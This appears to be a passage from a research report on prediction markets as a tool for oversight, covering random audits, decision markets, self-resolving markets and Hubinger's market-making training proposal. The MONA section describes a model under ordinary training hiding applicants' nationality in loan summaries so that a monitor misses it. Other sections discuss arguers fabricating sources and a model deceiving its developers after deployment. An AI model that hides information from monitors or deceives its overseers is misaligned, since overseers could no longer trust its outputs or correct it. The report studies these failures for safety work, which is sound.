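Buterin credits the idea to Hanson, who is less opposed to it than the exchange with Abramowicz suggests. Hanson wanted the least error-prone rule for the biggest decisions but accepted quicker and cheaper rules for small ones. The small decisions Buterin has in mind involve notes that correct misleading posts on social media and routine votes in online organisations where most members don't vote. Human experts won't study a question for a few dollars, but Buterin expects AI traders to give fairly good answers even in a market with $10 of trading. The experiments with AI traders offer only modest support for that so far.

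Abramowicz (2008), in *Why Normative Markets?*, adds some advantages unrelated to cost. If two-thirds of the possible judges would decide a case one way, an ordinary court still decides it the other way a third of the time, depending on who hears it, whereas a market forecast reflects the majority every time. Judges may also be more principled when their answer cannot affect the decision. Suppose a group has committed to a rule and now wants to do something that may break it. A judge who favours the action may be tempted to say that the rule allows it. Under Abramowicz's scheme, the group has already acted on the market's forecast by the time the judge speaks, so a dishonest ruling cannot change what the group did. One suggested use is immigration review, where markets could at least clear the backlog.

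*Prediction Markets and Law*, a sceptical law review note, argues that enthusiasm for such markets in law is misplaced. But supporters are right that the markets improve consistency, which is useful even if the judges are mediocre. The markets can predict what a judge would conclude without the judge having to review every case. That may be enough for an overseer who has too many reports to read. But if she can't see what is wrong with a report, a market that accurately predicts her judgment will have the same blind spot, unless the traders can show her the evidence she missed.

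### A price without reasons

The other main objection is that a price doesn't come with an explanation. *Markets That Explain Themselves*, a blog post from the AI company Gensyn, argues that the people who must act on a forecast see none of the private evidence or arguments that produced it.

In AI safety, the objection came up in a discussion of MONA, a training method from Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025). Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an AI's early steps for the results they eventually lead to, so it can teach the AI a long scheme that no human understands. MONA rewards each step only for how promising it looks to an overseer at the time, not for later results, so training gives the AI no incentive to prepare a trick whose purpose the overseer can't see.

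In one experiment on MONA, a language model reads a loan application, writes a summary of it, and then decides on the loan from the summary alone. In the artificial data, the applicant's nationality predicts repayment perfectly, while cash flow gives the right answer only 70% of the time. A monitor penalises summaries that mention nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to encode the nationality in the summary in a form the monitor missed, and its decisions became almost perfect. Under MONA, it didn't learn to do this, and its accuracy was close to 70%.

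The overseer's foresight limits what a MONA-trained model can do, and a prediction market might supplement it. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah's blog post *MONA* lists one among the acceptable sources of approval. A commenter replied that humans often can't interpret markets, and that traders might correctly guess that a step will lead to a good result without anyone understanding how. Someone replying to the comment agreed that if a market provides the approval, one can no longer say that individual humans understand the AI's strategy.

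The paper describes how this would go wrong with the loans. Traders might notice the coded nationality and forecast a high reward without mentioning that the model is cheating. The overseer would see the high price, approve the summary and train the model to cheat. In a market on whether the loan decision will be right, an honest summary would trade at about 0.70 and a coded one near 1, so she would reward the coded one more. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues don't rule delegation out, since it allows the AI to use more strategies, but they warn that the overseer has to worry about the predictor's incentives as well as the AI's.

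This is a serious objection, and it applies fully to a market that settles on the loan's outcome, because traders there profit from the code whether or not they mention it. A contract on whether the overseer, after studying the evidence, will judge the summary honest gives them a reason to point the code out, since she is unlikely to condemn the summary otherwise. She would then rely on an explanation she had checked, and the price would mainly be a way to pay traders for it. But she would get that explanation only if some trader could demonstrate the code to her, and a trader may be able to tell that a summary reveals the nationality without being able to say how.

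## Judging only a few cases

A contract on the overseer's verdict can't be settled until she gives one. If she has to study every report to do so, the market saves her no work. She can instead judge a few randomly chosen cases and raise the stakes on those.

Suppose an AI system hands in 1,000 reports, and each has its own market on whether the overseer will judge it plagiarised. She has time to study 50. After trading closes, she draws 50 reports at random and audits them, which means giving each one a full evaluation. Every report has the same chance of an audit, π = 0.05. She cancels all trades in the other 950 markets, and in the 50 audited ones she multiplies every gain and loss by 1/π, which is 20. If a trade would earn S on average in a market that was sure to settle, it now earns

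$$\pi\cdot\frac{1}{\pi}\,S + (1-\pi)\cdot 0 = S.$$

The same forecast therefore still maximises a trader's expected payment. This is true for all 1,000 reports, because nobody knows which 50 will be drawn. The table shows the position of a trader who believes the chance of a "plagiarised" verdict is 0.8 and moves the price from 0.5 to 0.8, with b = 100.

| What happens | Chance | Payment |
|---|---|---|
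| No audit | 95% | 0 |
| Audit, and the verdict is "plagiarised" | 4% | +940.0 |
| Audit, and the verdict is "original" | 1% | −1,832.6 |

The average is 19.3, the same as in the ordinary market.

Traders here would do best to forecast honestly even without the scaling, since multiplying every payment by the same positive number doesn't change which forecast is best. But without it the trader would expect to earn only 0.96, which may not justify the effort of inspecting the report. Similarly, if traders doubt the overseer's promise and think she will complete only 10 audits, their expected payment falls to a fifth. They then have less reason to inspect the report closely, though honest forecasting is still their best strategy.

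Auditing only some markets saves the overseer time but doesn't change the sponsor's maximum bill. A market that is certain to settle can cost the sponsor at most 69.3, while an audited one can cost 1,386.3. Auditing 50 of 1,000 markets can therefore cost 69,315 in total, the same as settling all 1,000 at 69.3 each.

The larger stakes are harder on traders with little money. Someone who can afford to lose 100 could move the price from 0.5 to 0.82 in an ordinary market, but only to 0.52 when payments are multiplied by 20. A trader who is active in all 1,000 markets is less affected, because exactly 50 of them will settle and the worst possible total loss is no larger than before. For this to help, the organiser would have to let traders use one pool of money to cover all their bets.

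An overseer who audits only a few cases can study each one much more thoroughly, which brings the market price closer to the truth. If she has 1,000 hours and 1,000 reports, she can spend one hour on every report or 20 hours on each of 50 reports.

Without a market, random audits would miss nearly all the copied reports. If 10 of the 1,000 reports are copied, 50 random audits will find 0.5 of them on average. The market can flag all 10 if some trader recognises the copying and could prove it to the auditor.

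### When the price decides what gets judged

An overseer might prefer to audit only the reports that look suspicious, such as those for which the price of "plagiarised" ends at 0.5 or higher. Suppose the price stands at 0.30 and a trader has evidence that it should be 0.45. If the trader moves the price to 0.45, there is no audit and the trade earns nothing. If the trader exaggerates and moves it to 0.50, the audit takes place and the trade earns 4.5 on average. A trader who bought at a high price and then found out that the report was original is tempted to push the price below 0.5, which prevents the audit and cancels the trader's losses.

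The rule also stops the overseer from learning when traders are wrong. Suppose she throws away, unread, every report that traders expect her to judge unsound. A hundred of these use an unfamiliar statistical method, and traders give each a 20% chance of her approval, though she would approve 60 of them. No trader loses money on this mistake, and she never sees any sign of it, because she never judges these reports. If she audited five of the hundred at random, she would probably find about three sound. If the price of 0.2 were right, she would find three or more only about 6% of the time.

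Researchers first studied this problem in decision markets, which Hanson proposed in 1999. A decision maker opens a market for each possible action to forecast how well it would turn out, then takes the action with the best forecast and cancels the other markets. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a manager who will hire one of two developers. The markets put developer A's chance of finishing on time at 60% and developer B's at 80%. An expert knows that A's chance is 70% and that B's price is correct. If the expert corrects only A's price, the manager still hires B and cancels A's market, so the correction earns nothing. The expert therefore also pushes B's price below 70%. The manager then hires A and cancels B's market, so the expert loses nothing on the false price. With b = 100, the expert gains 2.2 on average, and the manager's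 project has a 70% chance of finishing on time instead of 80%.

In 2010, the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm formalized this problem and proved that if the decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule makes honesty the best policy for every trader, even a myopic one. Chen and colleagues extended the result to any decision rule that gives some action no chance of being chosen. Their proof considers two experts who disagree only about that action. Any given forecast would earn both of them the same amount on average, so no payment can make each strictly prefer their own honest forecast.

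They also found the cure, which is the audit scaling in a more general form. The decision maker gives every action a some chance of being taken, call it d for the action in question, and pays

$$\frac{1}{d}\,s(\text{forecast for that action},\ \text{outcome}),$$

where s is any strictly proper scoring rule. The chance of payment and the multiplier cancel, so traders can't gain by influencing the decision. Suppose the manager hires the market's favourite 95% of the time and the other developer 5% of the time. The expert now expects 2.2 for correcting A's price whoever gets the job. Pushing B's price down to 69% costs 3.1 on average and gains nothing.

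An overseer can therefore use prices to guide her audits, provided that every report has some chance of an audit and she divides each payment by the actual chance that its report would be audited. For example, she might audit 50% of the reports priced above 0.5 and multiply their payments by 2, and audit 2% of those priced below 0.1 and multiply their payments by 50. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) notes that small chances make the rewards erratic and expose the decision maker to large losses. Chen and colleagues show how to calculate the smallest chance that a budget allows. If a market opens at 0.5 and ends at 0.8, the sponsor could owe 47.0 before scaling, so a sponsor who can pay at most 1,000 on any one report must give this one at least a 4.7% chance of an audit.

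Chen and colleagues doubted that managers would accept such a scheme, since nobody believes a manager who promises to hire the slower developer now and then. This objection is much weaker for audits, because the overseer only has to spend some hours studying a report that looks bad and needn't use it. But the objection is just as strong when she can only judge the work by putting it into practice, as with a program whose faults appear only when people rely on it.

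### Forecasting one researcher's conclusions

In *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, Ozzie Gooen and Jacob Lagerros describe a project in which they tried random judging with people. The idea came from Christiano's work on iterated amplification, a proposal for training AI systems to reproduce the results of slower, more careful reasoning.

The judge was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a researcher known for spot-checking the claims in books. She picked ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of the Industrial Revolution. One was that Britain's laws before industrialisation favoured industry more than Continental laws did. She spent three minutes on each claim and recorded a spread of values as her first estimate of how likely it was to be true. Nineteen forecasters, mostly recruited through forecasting circles, then predicted what she would say after about 45 minutes of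 research and explained their reasoning in comments. They earned more the further they beat the group's combined forecast. She then spent six hours researching eight of the ten claims, drawn at random.

The combined forecast had an average logarithmic score of about −0.5, which Gooen and Lagerros compare to giving a 70% probability to something that then happens. Their comparison fits base-2 logarithms, so these scores aren't directly comparable with the natural-logarithm scores elsewhere in this report. Van Nostrand's own three-minute estimates scored about −4, which is like giving a 5% probability to something that happens. A second group, made up of crowdworkers hired through a website for small online tasks, also scored about −4.

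The gap probably makes the forecasters look better than they were. Gooen and Lagerros suspect that much of the improvement on Van Nostrand's first estimates came from adding uncertainty. Most of the improvement came from the first two predictions on each claim. The crowdworkers were at a severe disadvantage because they had to predict the judge without knowing who she was.

Van Nostrand also read the forecasters' comments before she reached her conclusions. The organisers had removed the predictions and opinions but left the sources and calculations. After reaching her conclusions, she could read everything and change her mind, but she never did. This arrangement is good for oversight because the judge sees the forecasters' evidence. But it makes the accuracy figures harder to interpret, since the forecasters chose part of the evidence behind the conclusions they were predicting. Gooen and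 Lagerros themselves warn of a self-fulfilling prophecy.

The forecasts cost about 120% as much as asking Van Nostrand directly. Gooen and Lagerros put their benefit per unit of cost at 72 or 73% of hers, which implies that the forecasters supplied about 87% of the information she would have. At these prices, random audits can't save money. If she judged one claim in 20, the total cost per claim would be 1.25 times the cost of asking her. Audits would save her time, though, which matters if she is the only judge for thousands of claims. Using two forecasters per claim instead of 19 would have been far cheaper, and AI forecasters would presumably be cheaper still.

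The trial was a very mild test of audits. Eight in ten claims were due to be judged, so forecasters had nearly as much reason to work hard as if all of them were. The trial doesn't show how people behave when a claim has only a 5% chance of being judged.

Gooen and Lagerros suggest asking forecasters for their own beliefs as well as their predictions of the judge. This could help reveal the judge's bias, since someone who predicts her accurately and still disagrees with her may know something she doesn't. But the scoring rule rewards only the prediction, so forecasters can claim to disagree without affecting their scores, and an overseer would have to decide for herself whether to take the disagreement seriously.

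### Betting on a jury's valuation of software

Deep Funding, the scheme for dividing grants among open-source projects, has tried something similar with real money. In late 2025 its operators collected about 700 comparisons covering 45 projects, in which experts said which of two projects was worth more to Ethereum and by how much. According to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, the operators' status report, 30 entrants then competed to build a model that predicted the experts' judgments, and the winning model divided the grants. Traders also staked over $10,000 in a prediction market that settled on the same judgments.

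The operators gave ten model builders money to trade with. Five made a profit and three a small loss. The operators put in about $44,000 so that there would always be someone to trade with, and got about $38,000 back. They count the $6,000 loss as the price of the information. That is reasonable only if trading moved the prices closer to the experts' judgments, which they assume but don't show. The traders' profits don't show it either, because the $6,000 the operators lost would have gone to traders whether or not the prices improved.

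A larger round in 2026 will divide $350,000 among 98 projects and the software they depend on. At the time of the status report, about 50 evaluators had supplied 500 judgments, but traders had staked only $1,500. The opening prices came from the model that won the trial, so unless trading increases, its prices will determine most of the allocation. Settlement must wait until the following grants round ends.

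The jurors' verdicts are also unreliable. Allan Niemerg, who built the jurors' software, found in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that jurors in the trial disagreed 40% of the time about which of two projects should rank higher. The typical juror rated the project they preferred five times as valuable as the other, while the ratio that best fitted all the answers together was 1.8. One juror rated Solidity, a programming language, 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for programmers. When the answers were combined, Solidity received about a quarter of the money because of that one judgment.

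For the 2026 round, Niemerg added AI-written summaries and a suggested answer to each comparison. Jurors liked the summaries. The suggestions are riskier because the AI starts from an existing set of project weights and is told to depart from it less than 10% of the time. A trader who knows those weights may be able to predict the jury's answers without knowing anything about the software. Only about 20 jurors had finished when Niemerg wrote, and a committee of three decides which of their judgments count.

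A large crowd's decisions may be easier for models to predict. In a related 2025 contest, 11 models forecast how a funding round would split $1.5 million among its applicants. The best model had an error of 0.016, compared with about 0.04 for guessing, according to the *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective*.

Yeung and colleagues want the jury in Deep Funding's design to examine projects whose prices are volatile or show signs of manipulation, and any project that someone pays to have judged. This selection isn't random, yet their case for one kind of market depends on random choice. That market predicts how much credit a project should keep instead of passing to the code it builds on. They compare its traders to students who must revise every topic because any topic might be in the exam.

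The two approaches conflict even if every trader is honest. Suppose a jury would give a project a score of either 0.6 or 0.8, with equal chances, so the right forecast is 0.70. The project's developers have a good idea which it will be. They pay for a judgment 30% of the time when the score would be 0.8 and 10% of the time when it would be 0.6. Three-quarters of the judgments therefore give a score of 0.8, and the average score is 0.75. Since trades count only if a judgment happens, that average is the best price. The organisers can't correct this by scaling the traders' payouts, because they don't know how the chance of a judgment depends on the score.

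Yeung and colleagues see paid judgments mainly as a deterrent, because someone who inflates a project's price knows that a rival can pay for the jury to judge it. The organisers could keep this deterrent by letting paid judgments correct the grants while settling the trades only on a random sample.

### Markets that settle without a judge

Some questions are too hard or too expensive to judge even occasionally. Srinivasan and colleagues designed their self-resolving market for these questions, and it uses the last trader's forecast in place of a verdict.

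The market closes with a fixed probability α after each forecast, so nobody knows that they are last until it is too late to exploit it. If the sponsor wants to score 20 traders on average and pay the last four a flat fee, α is 1/24. About one time in six, the market will close within four forecasts and score nobody. The sponsor can run it as an LMSR, with the usual prices. At the close, each share pays the last trader's stated probability in dollars, so it pays 80 cents if the last forecast was 0.8.

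The flat fee is meant to stop a trader from profiting by misleading the next one. In Srinivasan and colleagues' example, the price is 0.5 and the first trader's private signal will put the right probability at either 0.49 or 0.99. The second trader knows almost nothing. Suppose the right probability is 0.49. With b = 100, an honest forecast earns the first trader 0.02. Claiming 0.99 earns about 64, because the second trader believes the claim and repeats it, which settles the market at 0.99. Hiding the first forecast from the second trader doesn't help, because the first trader then earns the most by shifting its forecast toward what an uninformed person would say.

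A lie affects the last forecast less when more traders contribute independent evidence. If the last trader also knows the results of three independent checks, each 80% accurate, claiming 0.99 still gains 15.9 on average, but with four checks it loses 16.1. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that a trader's influence on the last forecast shrinks exponentially with the number of independent signals that come in between, so honesty is an equilibrium when there are enough of these signals.

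The proof requires traders to share initial beliefs and receive independent signals. They must also be rational and indifferent to risk, and each must know that the others are. Each trades only once. Different signals must lead to different forecasts, so that others can work out what a trader saw. Every signal must carry a minimum amount of information, but none may be too decisive.

The limit on decisive signals is a problem for informed oversight, where a single AI may hold the decisive fact. The more decisive a signal could be, the more independent evidence it takes to expose someone who only pretends to have it. It is also doubtful that AI traders would provide independent evidence. If ten copies of one model make the same mistake, they will agree with each other, and the last copy will settle the market on that mistake.

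Traders can also predict each other instead of the truth. If everyone expects the final forecast to be 0.99, then 0.99 is the best forecast whatever the evidence. Those who repeat it earn nothing, but whoever first moves the price there from 0.5 earns about 64. Traders could also all swap the meanings of yes and no, and in a market that opened at 0.5 they would earn exactly what honest traders do. Srinivasan and colleagues consider such equilibria less plausible than honesty. They found a worse one in a version that scores each trader against someone a fixed, even number of places later. If traders alternate between 0 and 1, each agrees with the trader they are scored against and contradicts the one before, so the sponsor owes each an infinite amount. Scoring everyone against a single final trader limits the sponsor's loss.

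*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls a self-resolving market a bubble with no fundamental value. It reports two experiments on simpler versions. One from 2020, which used play money, found them as accurate as ordinary markets, and one from 2012 found them slightly less accurate. Researchers also ran a market on the results of replications, but the replications took so long that they settled the market on its final prices. The market had predicted 75% of the results correctly, but the traders had expected a normal settlement, so their accuracy is not evidence for self-resolving markets. Srinivasan and colleagues called for their own design to be tested.

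*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) points out that the final trader has enormous power, which only the random close limits. The paper raises concerns about the rule that each trader takes part once, and about running a market that anyone may join. Someone who trades under many names and makes a third of the forecasts has about a one in three chance of settling everyone else's bets. An overseer with a few trusted reviewers could avoid this by making them the last traders, an option that Srinivasan and colleagues mention. This brings back a judge, though one who starts from everything the earlier traders have revealed.

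*Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes settling a market on the evidence traders submit instead of on a final opinion. Traders can state a probability, submit evidence that helps to decide between the possible answers, or do both. A trader who has found the stolen book can therefore submit it. Somebody still has to check that the book is real. The paper considers paying traders to check each other's evidence, but this again works only if more than one of them can tell whether it is real.

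## Training a predictor against an arguer

An overseer who has judged some cases thoroughly can also train a model to predict her verdicts, then rely on it for cases she has no time to study. But a model that learns from her unaided verdicts will learn her blind spots too. *AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes training the predictor together with a second model, the arguer, which writes arguments for her to read before she judges.

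### The procedure

The simplest version handles yes-or-no questions. Each training question goes through four steps.

1. The predictor states the probability that the overseer will say yes at the end of the procedure.
2. The arguer writes whatever text will move that prediction furthest, in either direction.
3. The predictor reads the text and predicts again. The two models continue until the prediction settles or the rounds run out.
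4. The overseer reads everything the arguer wrote and gives her own probability that the answer is yes.

Training then adjusts both models. Afterward, the developer discards the arguer and uses the predictor alone. The predictor then has to give the answer that the overseer would have reached after hearing the arguments, without being given any arguments itself.

Each model has a loss, which is a number that training tries to reduce. Write $p_t$ for the prediction in round t and $p^*$ for the overseer's final probability. In symbols, Hubinger's description comes to something like this:

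$$L_{\text{predictor},t} = -p^*\ln p_t-(1-p^*)\ln(1-p_t), \qquad L_{\text{arguer},t} = -\,|p_{t+1}-p_t|.$$

The predictor's loss is the negative logarithmic score, so the predictor does best by forecasting the overseer's final probability. The arguer's loss is lower the further its argument moves the next prediction. The last round has no next prediction, so either the overseer's verdict is used instead or the predictor runs once more.

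Suppose the question is whether a novel is plagiarised, and the procedure lasts three rounds.

| Round | Prediction | What the arguer writes | Next prediction | Predictor's loss | Arguer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | Five chapters follow a forgotten 1931 novel scene by scene | 0.90 | 2.55 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.90 | Both novels retell the same folk tale | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.40 | They share forty lines of dialogue that aren't in the folk tale | 0.85 (the verdict) | 0.86 | 0.45 |

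The overseer reads all three arguments and puts the probability of plagiarism at 0.85. If the predictor had started at 0.85 and stayed there, its loss would have been 0.42 in every round, the lowest possible. Training therefore pushes it to recognise the copied scenes unprompted and to ignore the folk-tale argument, which the overseer won't believe once she has seen the reply. When the predictor has learned this, the folk-tale argument no longer changes its prediction, so the arguer gets no reward for making it.

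The scheme never penalizes the arguer for a bad argument, so it depends on the predictor learning to see through misleading ones. Until the predictor does, the arguer is well rewarded for making them. In round 2, the arguer earned 0.50 for moving the prediction away from the eventual verdict. Under the LMSR with b = 100, a trader who moved the price from 0.90 to 0.40 would have lost 42.1 when the market settled on a verdict of 0.85.

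### Why a stable prediction should mean something

Hubinger got the idea from a trader who can influence the event that a market is about. The price is p, the trader has a small budget B, and some action would change the probability of the event to q. The trader buys shares and then acts, for an expected profit of

$$B\,\frac{q-p}{p}\ \text{ if } q>p, \qquad B\,\frac{p-q}{1-p}\ \text{ if } q<p.$$

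In both cases the profit grows with the distance between p and q. At a price of 0.05, an action that raises the probability to 0.90 earns 17 times the budget, while an action that lowers it to zero earns about 5% of the budget. The arguer's loss also depends on the distance between p and q, but it changes at the same rate in both directions.

If such traders are active and the price stays stable, presumably none of them has an action that would change the probability much. The price already accounts for everything they could do, even if they haven't done it. When the event is the overseer's verdict, the actions are arguments, so a stable price forecasts what she would think after hearing every argument anyone could make. Hubinger calls this a sort of reflective equilibrium, philosophers' term for the state in which further reflection no longer changes a person's beliefs.

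In the training scheme, the predictor acts as the market maker and the arguer as the trader. One difference is that each run has a limited number of rounds. It is probably more important that the prediction is stable only against arguments this arguer can find. If the arguer couldn't find the 1931 novel, the prediction would stay at 0.05 and look settled.

The proposal grew out of debate, a 2018 scheme in which two AI systems defend opposing answers before a human judge. Hubinger argues that in debate the judge sees only the case for the two most convincing answers, while market making should cover every potentially convincing position. For questions that need more than a yes or no, the predictor would assign a probability to each answer the overseer might write, as language models already do for text. The arguer would then try to shift this whole distribution. In the comments on the post,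 Hubinger said that market making probably has the better equilibrium, but that this wasn't a strong belief.

Other researchers have proposed related ways to pay for persuasion. Katja Grace suggested paying a possible liar for changing the buyer's mind. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) describes a mechanism that extends market making to other decisions.

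### Caring only about the present round

Both models have to be myopic, meaning that each tries to reduce its loss in the current round and ignores later rounds. Suppose the question is how many of 100 tossed coins landed heads, and only the arguer has seen them. If it reveals them all at once, the prediction moves away from 50 by about 4 on average. If it reveals one coin per round, the prediction moves by 0.5 each time, for a total of 50. An arguer that adds up its rewards over all the rounds will therefore reveal the coins slowly, while a myopic arguer will reveal them all immediately, because 4 is more than 0.5.

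Christiano had concluded that this problem made Grace's scheme unworkable. Hubinger counts the need for myopia as an advantage because he thinks nearly every training proposal needs it in some form. A debater, for example, must not care about anything beyond the present debate. Otherwise it might behave well in training so that its developers deploy it, and then pursue other goals. To rule this out, inspectors would have to find out how far ahead the debater plans. In market making, neither model should plan beyond the current round, so inspectors need only find out whether a model plans across rounds at all. Hubinger suspects this is considerably easier. That seems plausible, but it is a guess about inspection tools that nobody had built.

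Hubinger would enforce myopia by adding a penalty to both models' losses. The penalty depends on the predictor's forecast of what the overseer would conclude about each model, including the predictor itself, if she could inspect the model's internal workings. These forecasts should improve as the predictor does, provided that the training includes many questions of this kind. But a predictor that had already become deceptive could falsely forecast that the overseer would find nothing wrong with it, so the plan relies on catching the first signs of planning before the predictor becomes deceptive.

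A model that only makes predictions isn't automatically myopic either, because a prediction can affect whether it comes true. Hubinger therefore wants the predictor checked for myopia as well as the arguer.

When a commenter asked what the method would produce using current techniques at a larger scale, Hubinger guessed that it would produce a model that would try to trick its developers. The proposal describes a goal that would be good to train towards, but Hubinger doesn't claim to know how to make a model adopt it.

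### Persuasive falsehoods

The scheme also assumes that good arguments eventually persuade the overseer more than bad ones do. If she finds some falsehood more convincing than anything said against it, the predictor will learn to forecast that she will believe it. Hubinger accepts that this could happen even after she has heard all the counterarguments, and that debate has the same problem.

The proposed defence is cross-examination. Each argument comes with a stored copy of the arguer from when it wrote the argument. In later rounds, the arguer can question this copy or inspect its internal workings. Suppose the arguer invented the 1931 novel in round 1 to raise the prediction from 0.05 to 0.90. In round 2, the arguer asks the stored copy several times who published the book, gets different answers and shows them to the overseer. The prediction falls back to 0.05, and the arguer scores 0.85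 for exposing its own earlier lie. The predictor gradually learns that invented sources are later exposed and stops changing its prediction when it sees one, so the arguer no longer gains anything by lying.

This should work best against plain fabrication. It is less useful when the arguer selects true but misleading facts or makes an honest mistake, because its answers may still be consistent. It also needs a round after the lie. If the procedure runs until the prediction settles, a lie that moves the prediction triggers another round. With a fixed number of rounds, the arguer can lie in the last one without being answered.

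Another commenter described an attack that cross-examination can't counter. The arguer's first text persuades the overseer to accept a false answer and read no further. Later rebuttals don't change her verdict because she never sees them, so the predictor correctly ignores them and its prediction settles on the false answer. The commenter noted that debate seems to have this weakness too.

### How hard the questions can be

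Commenters disagreed at length about how difficult a question market making can handle. One argued that it can handle only questions whose answers have short proofs that the overseer can check, which is roughly the class NP. Debate can in theory reach PSPACE, which is thought to be much larger and contains every problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. A debate judge only has to decide which of two arguments is better, whereas the overseer in market making has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments herself.

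The commenter's example is adding up a long list of numbers when the overseer can add only two at a time. Suppose there are a million numbers. In a debate, one side states a total for each half of the list, and the opponent challenges whichever half is wrong. They keep splitting the disputed half, and after about 20 splits they reach a single number the judge can look up. In market making, the overseer has no reason to trust the arguer's total for half the list, so the arguer would have to take her through about a million additions.

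Hubinger replied that the arguer can get around this by quoting the predictor's answers to smaller questions. The overseer agrees to listen to only two kinds of argument. For a list with one number, the arguer may point out that the total is that number. For a longer list, the arguer may quote the predictor's totals for the two halves and add them.

A predictor might answer 20 when asked to sum the list 3, 5, 2, 7. Its totals for the two halves, 8 and 9, are right, so the arguer quotes them, the overseer adds them up, and the prediction moves to 17. If the predictor had been wrong about the first half, the arguer could have corrected that total by quoting the predictor's answers for 3 and for 5. The only predictor that no argument can move is one that gets every list right. Each question takes only one short argument, however long the list.

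Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, extended this argument to computation in general. The overseer checks a single step of a computer program, and the arguer quotes the predictor on the program's state one step earlier. Hubinger proved that this lets market making reach every yes-or-no problem that a program can solve in exponential time (the class EXP). If the models and the overseer can also use pointers, which are references to texts too long to read in full, it reaches every yes-or-no problem that a program can solve at all. A follow-up post, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, proved that several rival schemes also reach EXP. It still listed basic debate at PSPACE, but the list gives only what researchers had proved so far, so a scheme might reach further.

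These proofs assume a perfectly trained predictor and an overseer who follows a prescribed strategy exactly. A commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* objected that no physical machine is likely to solve such problems efficiently, so an argument about perfect models doesn't establish that real ones are safe. Someone else replied that knowing what would happen at the optimum is still useful, just as people trust a learning algorithm more if they know it would succeed with unlimited data.

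The reply is reasonable, but small errors compound quickly in this construction. Totaling 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions. If each is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, all of them will be right for only about one list in 29,000. Another commenter on the original proposal warned more generally that, with such errors, training would not necessarily reward the correct answer.

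### Arguments that go in a circle

When the arguer quotes the predictor, the overseer also has to trust answers that she can't check. The commenter who had raised the NP objection gave an example of how this can fail. The predictor claims that 8 − 5 = 2 and that 2 + 5 = 8, and the arguer defends each claim by quoting the other. Both are wrong, but each follows from the other. The example stands in for equations so long that the overseer can check the algebra linking them but not the equations themselves.

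The number-summing construction avoids circular arguments because every argument refers to shorter lists, and the shortest lists need no support. Hubinger believes an overseer could in theory require this kind of ordering for any question a computer can answer. The commenter thought this was no more practical than asking the overseer to write down a perfect description of everything she wants.

A third participant was more hopeful. An overseer who knows how the system works should trust the predictor more on simple questions than on hard ones, so she should find a direct sum more convincing than a roundabout argument by subtraction. During training, correct answers would then spread from easy questions to harder ones. Another suggestion was to run the full procedure on some of the smaller questions, like a random audit. Both ideas are sensible for arithmetic, but it is much less clear which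 questions count as simpler when the original question is, for example, whether a research plan is sound, as several people in the discussion agreed.

Short circular arguments are easier to handle in debate than in market making, because the judge in a debate sees the whole chain of argument and the opponent can point out where it loops. The overseer in market making sees only one link of that chain.

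The construction also needs an overseer who ignores everything else. Suppose the arguer claims to have picked two of 100 numbers at random, found 20 and 30, and estimated the total at 2,500. In fact, it chose two of the largest, and the true total is about 1,000. If this claim shifts the overseer's estimate at all, the arguer has a reason to make it. Hubinger answered that the arguer gains nothing from the trick as long as some further argument would undo it, but that holds only if the further argument fits into the rounds available.

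### When the process never settles

The same commenter doubted that the predictions would settle at all. Suppose both models can see a large set of coins, but the overseer can look at only one per round. She counts each unseen coin as half a head, which would be fair if the arguer chose the coins at random. If the predictor gave the right answer from the start and never changed it, the arguer would earn nothing. By revealing coins at random, the arguer stops the predictor from anticipating its choices and earns about 0.5 per round.

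A case with 100 coins, 70 heads and ten rounds shows how badly this can turn out. If the arguer reveals ten tails, the overseer's final estimate is 0 + 90/2 = 45. If it reveals ten heads, her final estimate is 10 + 90/2 = 55. Once the predictor expects tails, another tail doesn't move it, but a head moves it by 1, so the arguer switches to heads. The predictor then learns to expect heads, and tails become the better choice again. The two reach a balance only when the arguer reveals heads and tails equally often, in an order the predictor can't guess. The predictor then opens at 50, the overseer's estimate with no evidence, whether 70 of the coins are heads or only 30.

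Hubinger replied that an arguer which deliberately keeps the predictor uncertain isn't myopic in the sense the proposal needs. The arguer should choose the argument that most shifts the predictor's current prediction, without considering how its own habits have shaped the predictor's expectations. The commenter asked how anyone would train such an arguer. Hubinger suggested starting with a training method that gives the model no reason to look beyond the current round, and adding the checks for myopia. Hubinger admitted that whether this would work was "still pretty unknown".

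The reply helps when there are enough rounds to reveal every coin, because the arguer then has no reason to stay silent just to be unpredictable. It doesn't seem to help in the 100-coin case, where the forecast still ends at 50 even though the arguer treats the predictor as fixed. The problem there is the overseer's rule for unseen coins. A better rule exists, since the arguer could quote the predictor's forecasts for smaller piles of coins, as in the number-summing construction. But the commenter doubted that an overseer would find the right rule for every question she might want to ask.

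Some questions may also take people far longer to settle than any training run allows. One commenter imagined asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea, which people still dispute centuries later. If training stops after a fixed number of rounds, the predictor learns to forecast the overseer's opinion at that point, which may depend mostly on her temperament and prior beliefs. Hubinger would instead train until the prediction settles. The developer could leave out questions for which it never settles, but nobody knows what the predictor would then do if asked one. This is a serious gap because an overseer would probably want help most with questions of that kind.

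### Tests with language models

Holmes (2024), in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, built a small working version and found that openly available language models could play both roles. The demonstration left out the training steps, and Holmes did not claim that it tested whether the method works.

*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu et al., 2025) reports a larger experiment with 16 models from three families, each of which played both roles. The predictor gave a claim, its reasoning and a probability, and the arguer read these and wrote one sentence to raise or lower the probability as much as possible. This continued until the predictor had made ten predictions, or until its last three lay within 0.2 of each other. One question asked whether it was morally wrong to have used dishwashing liquid to clean the dishes, and the predictor put the probability at zero.

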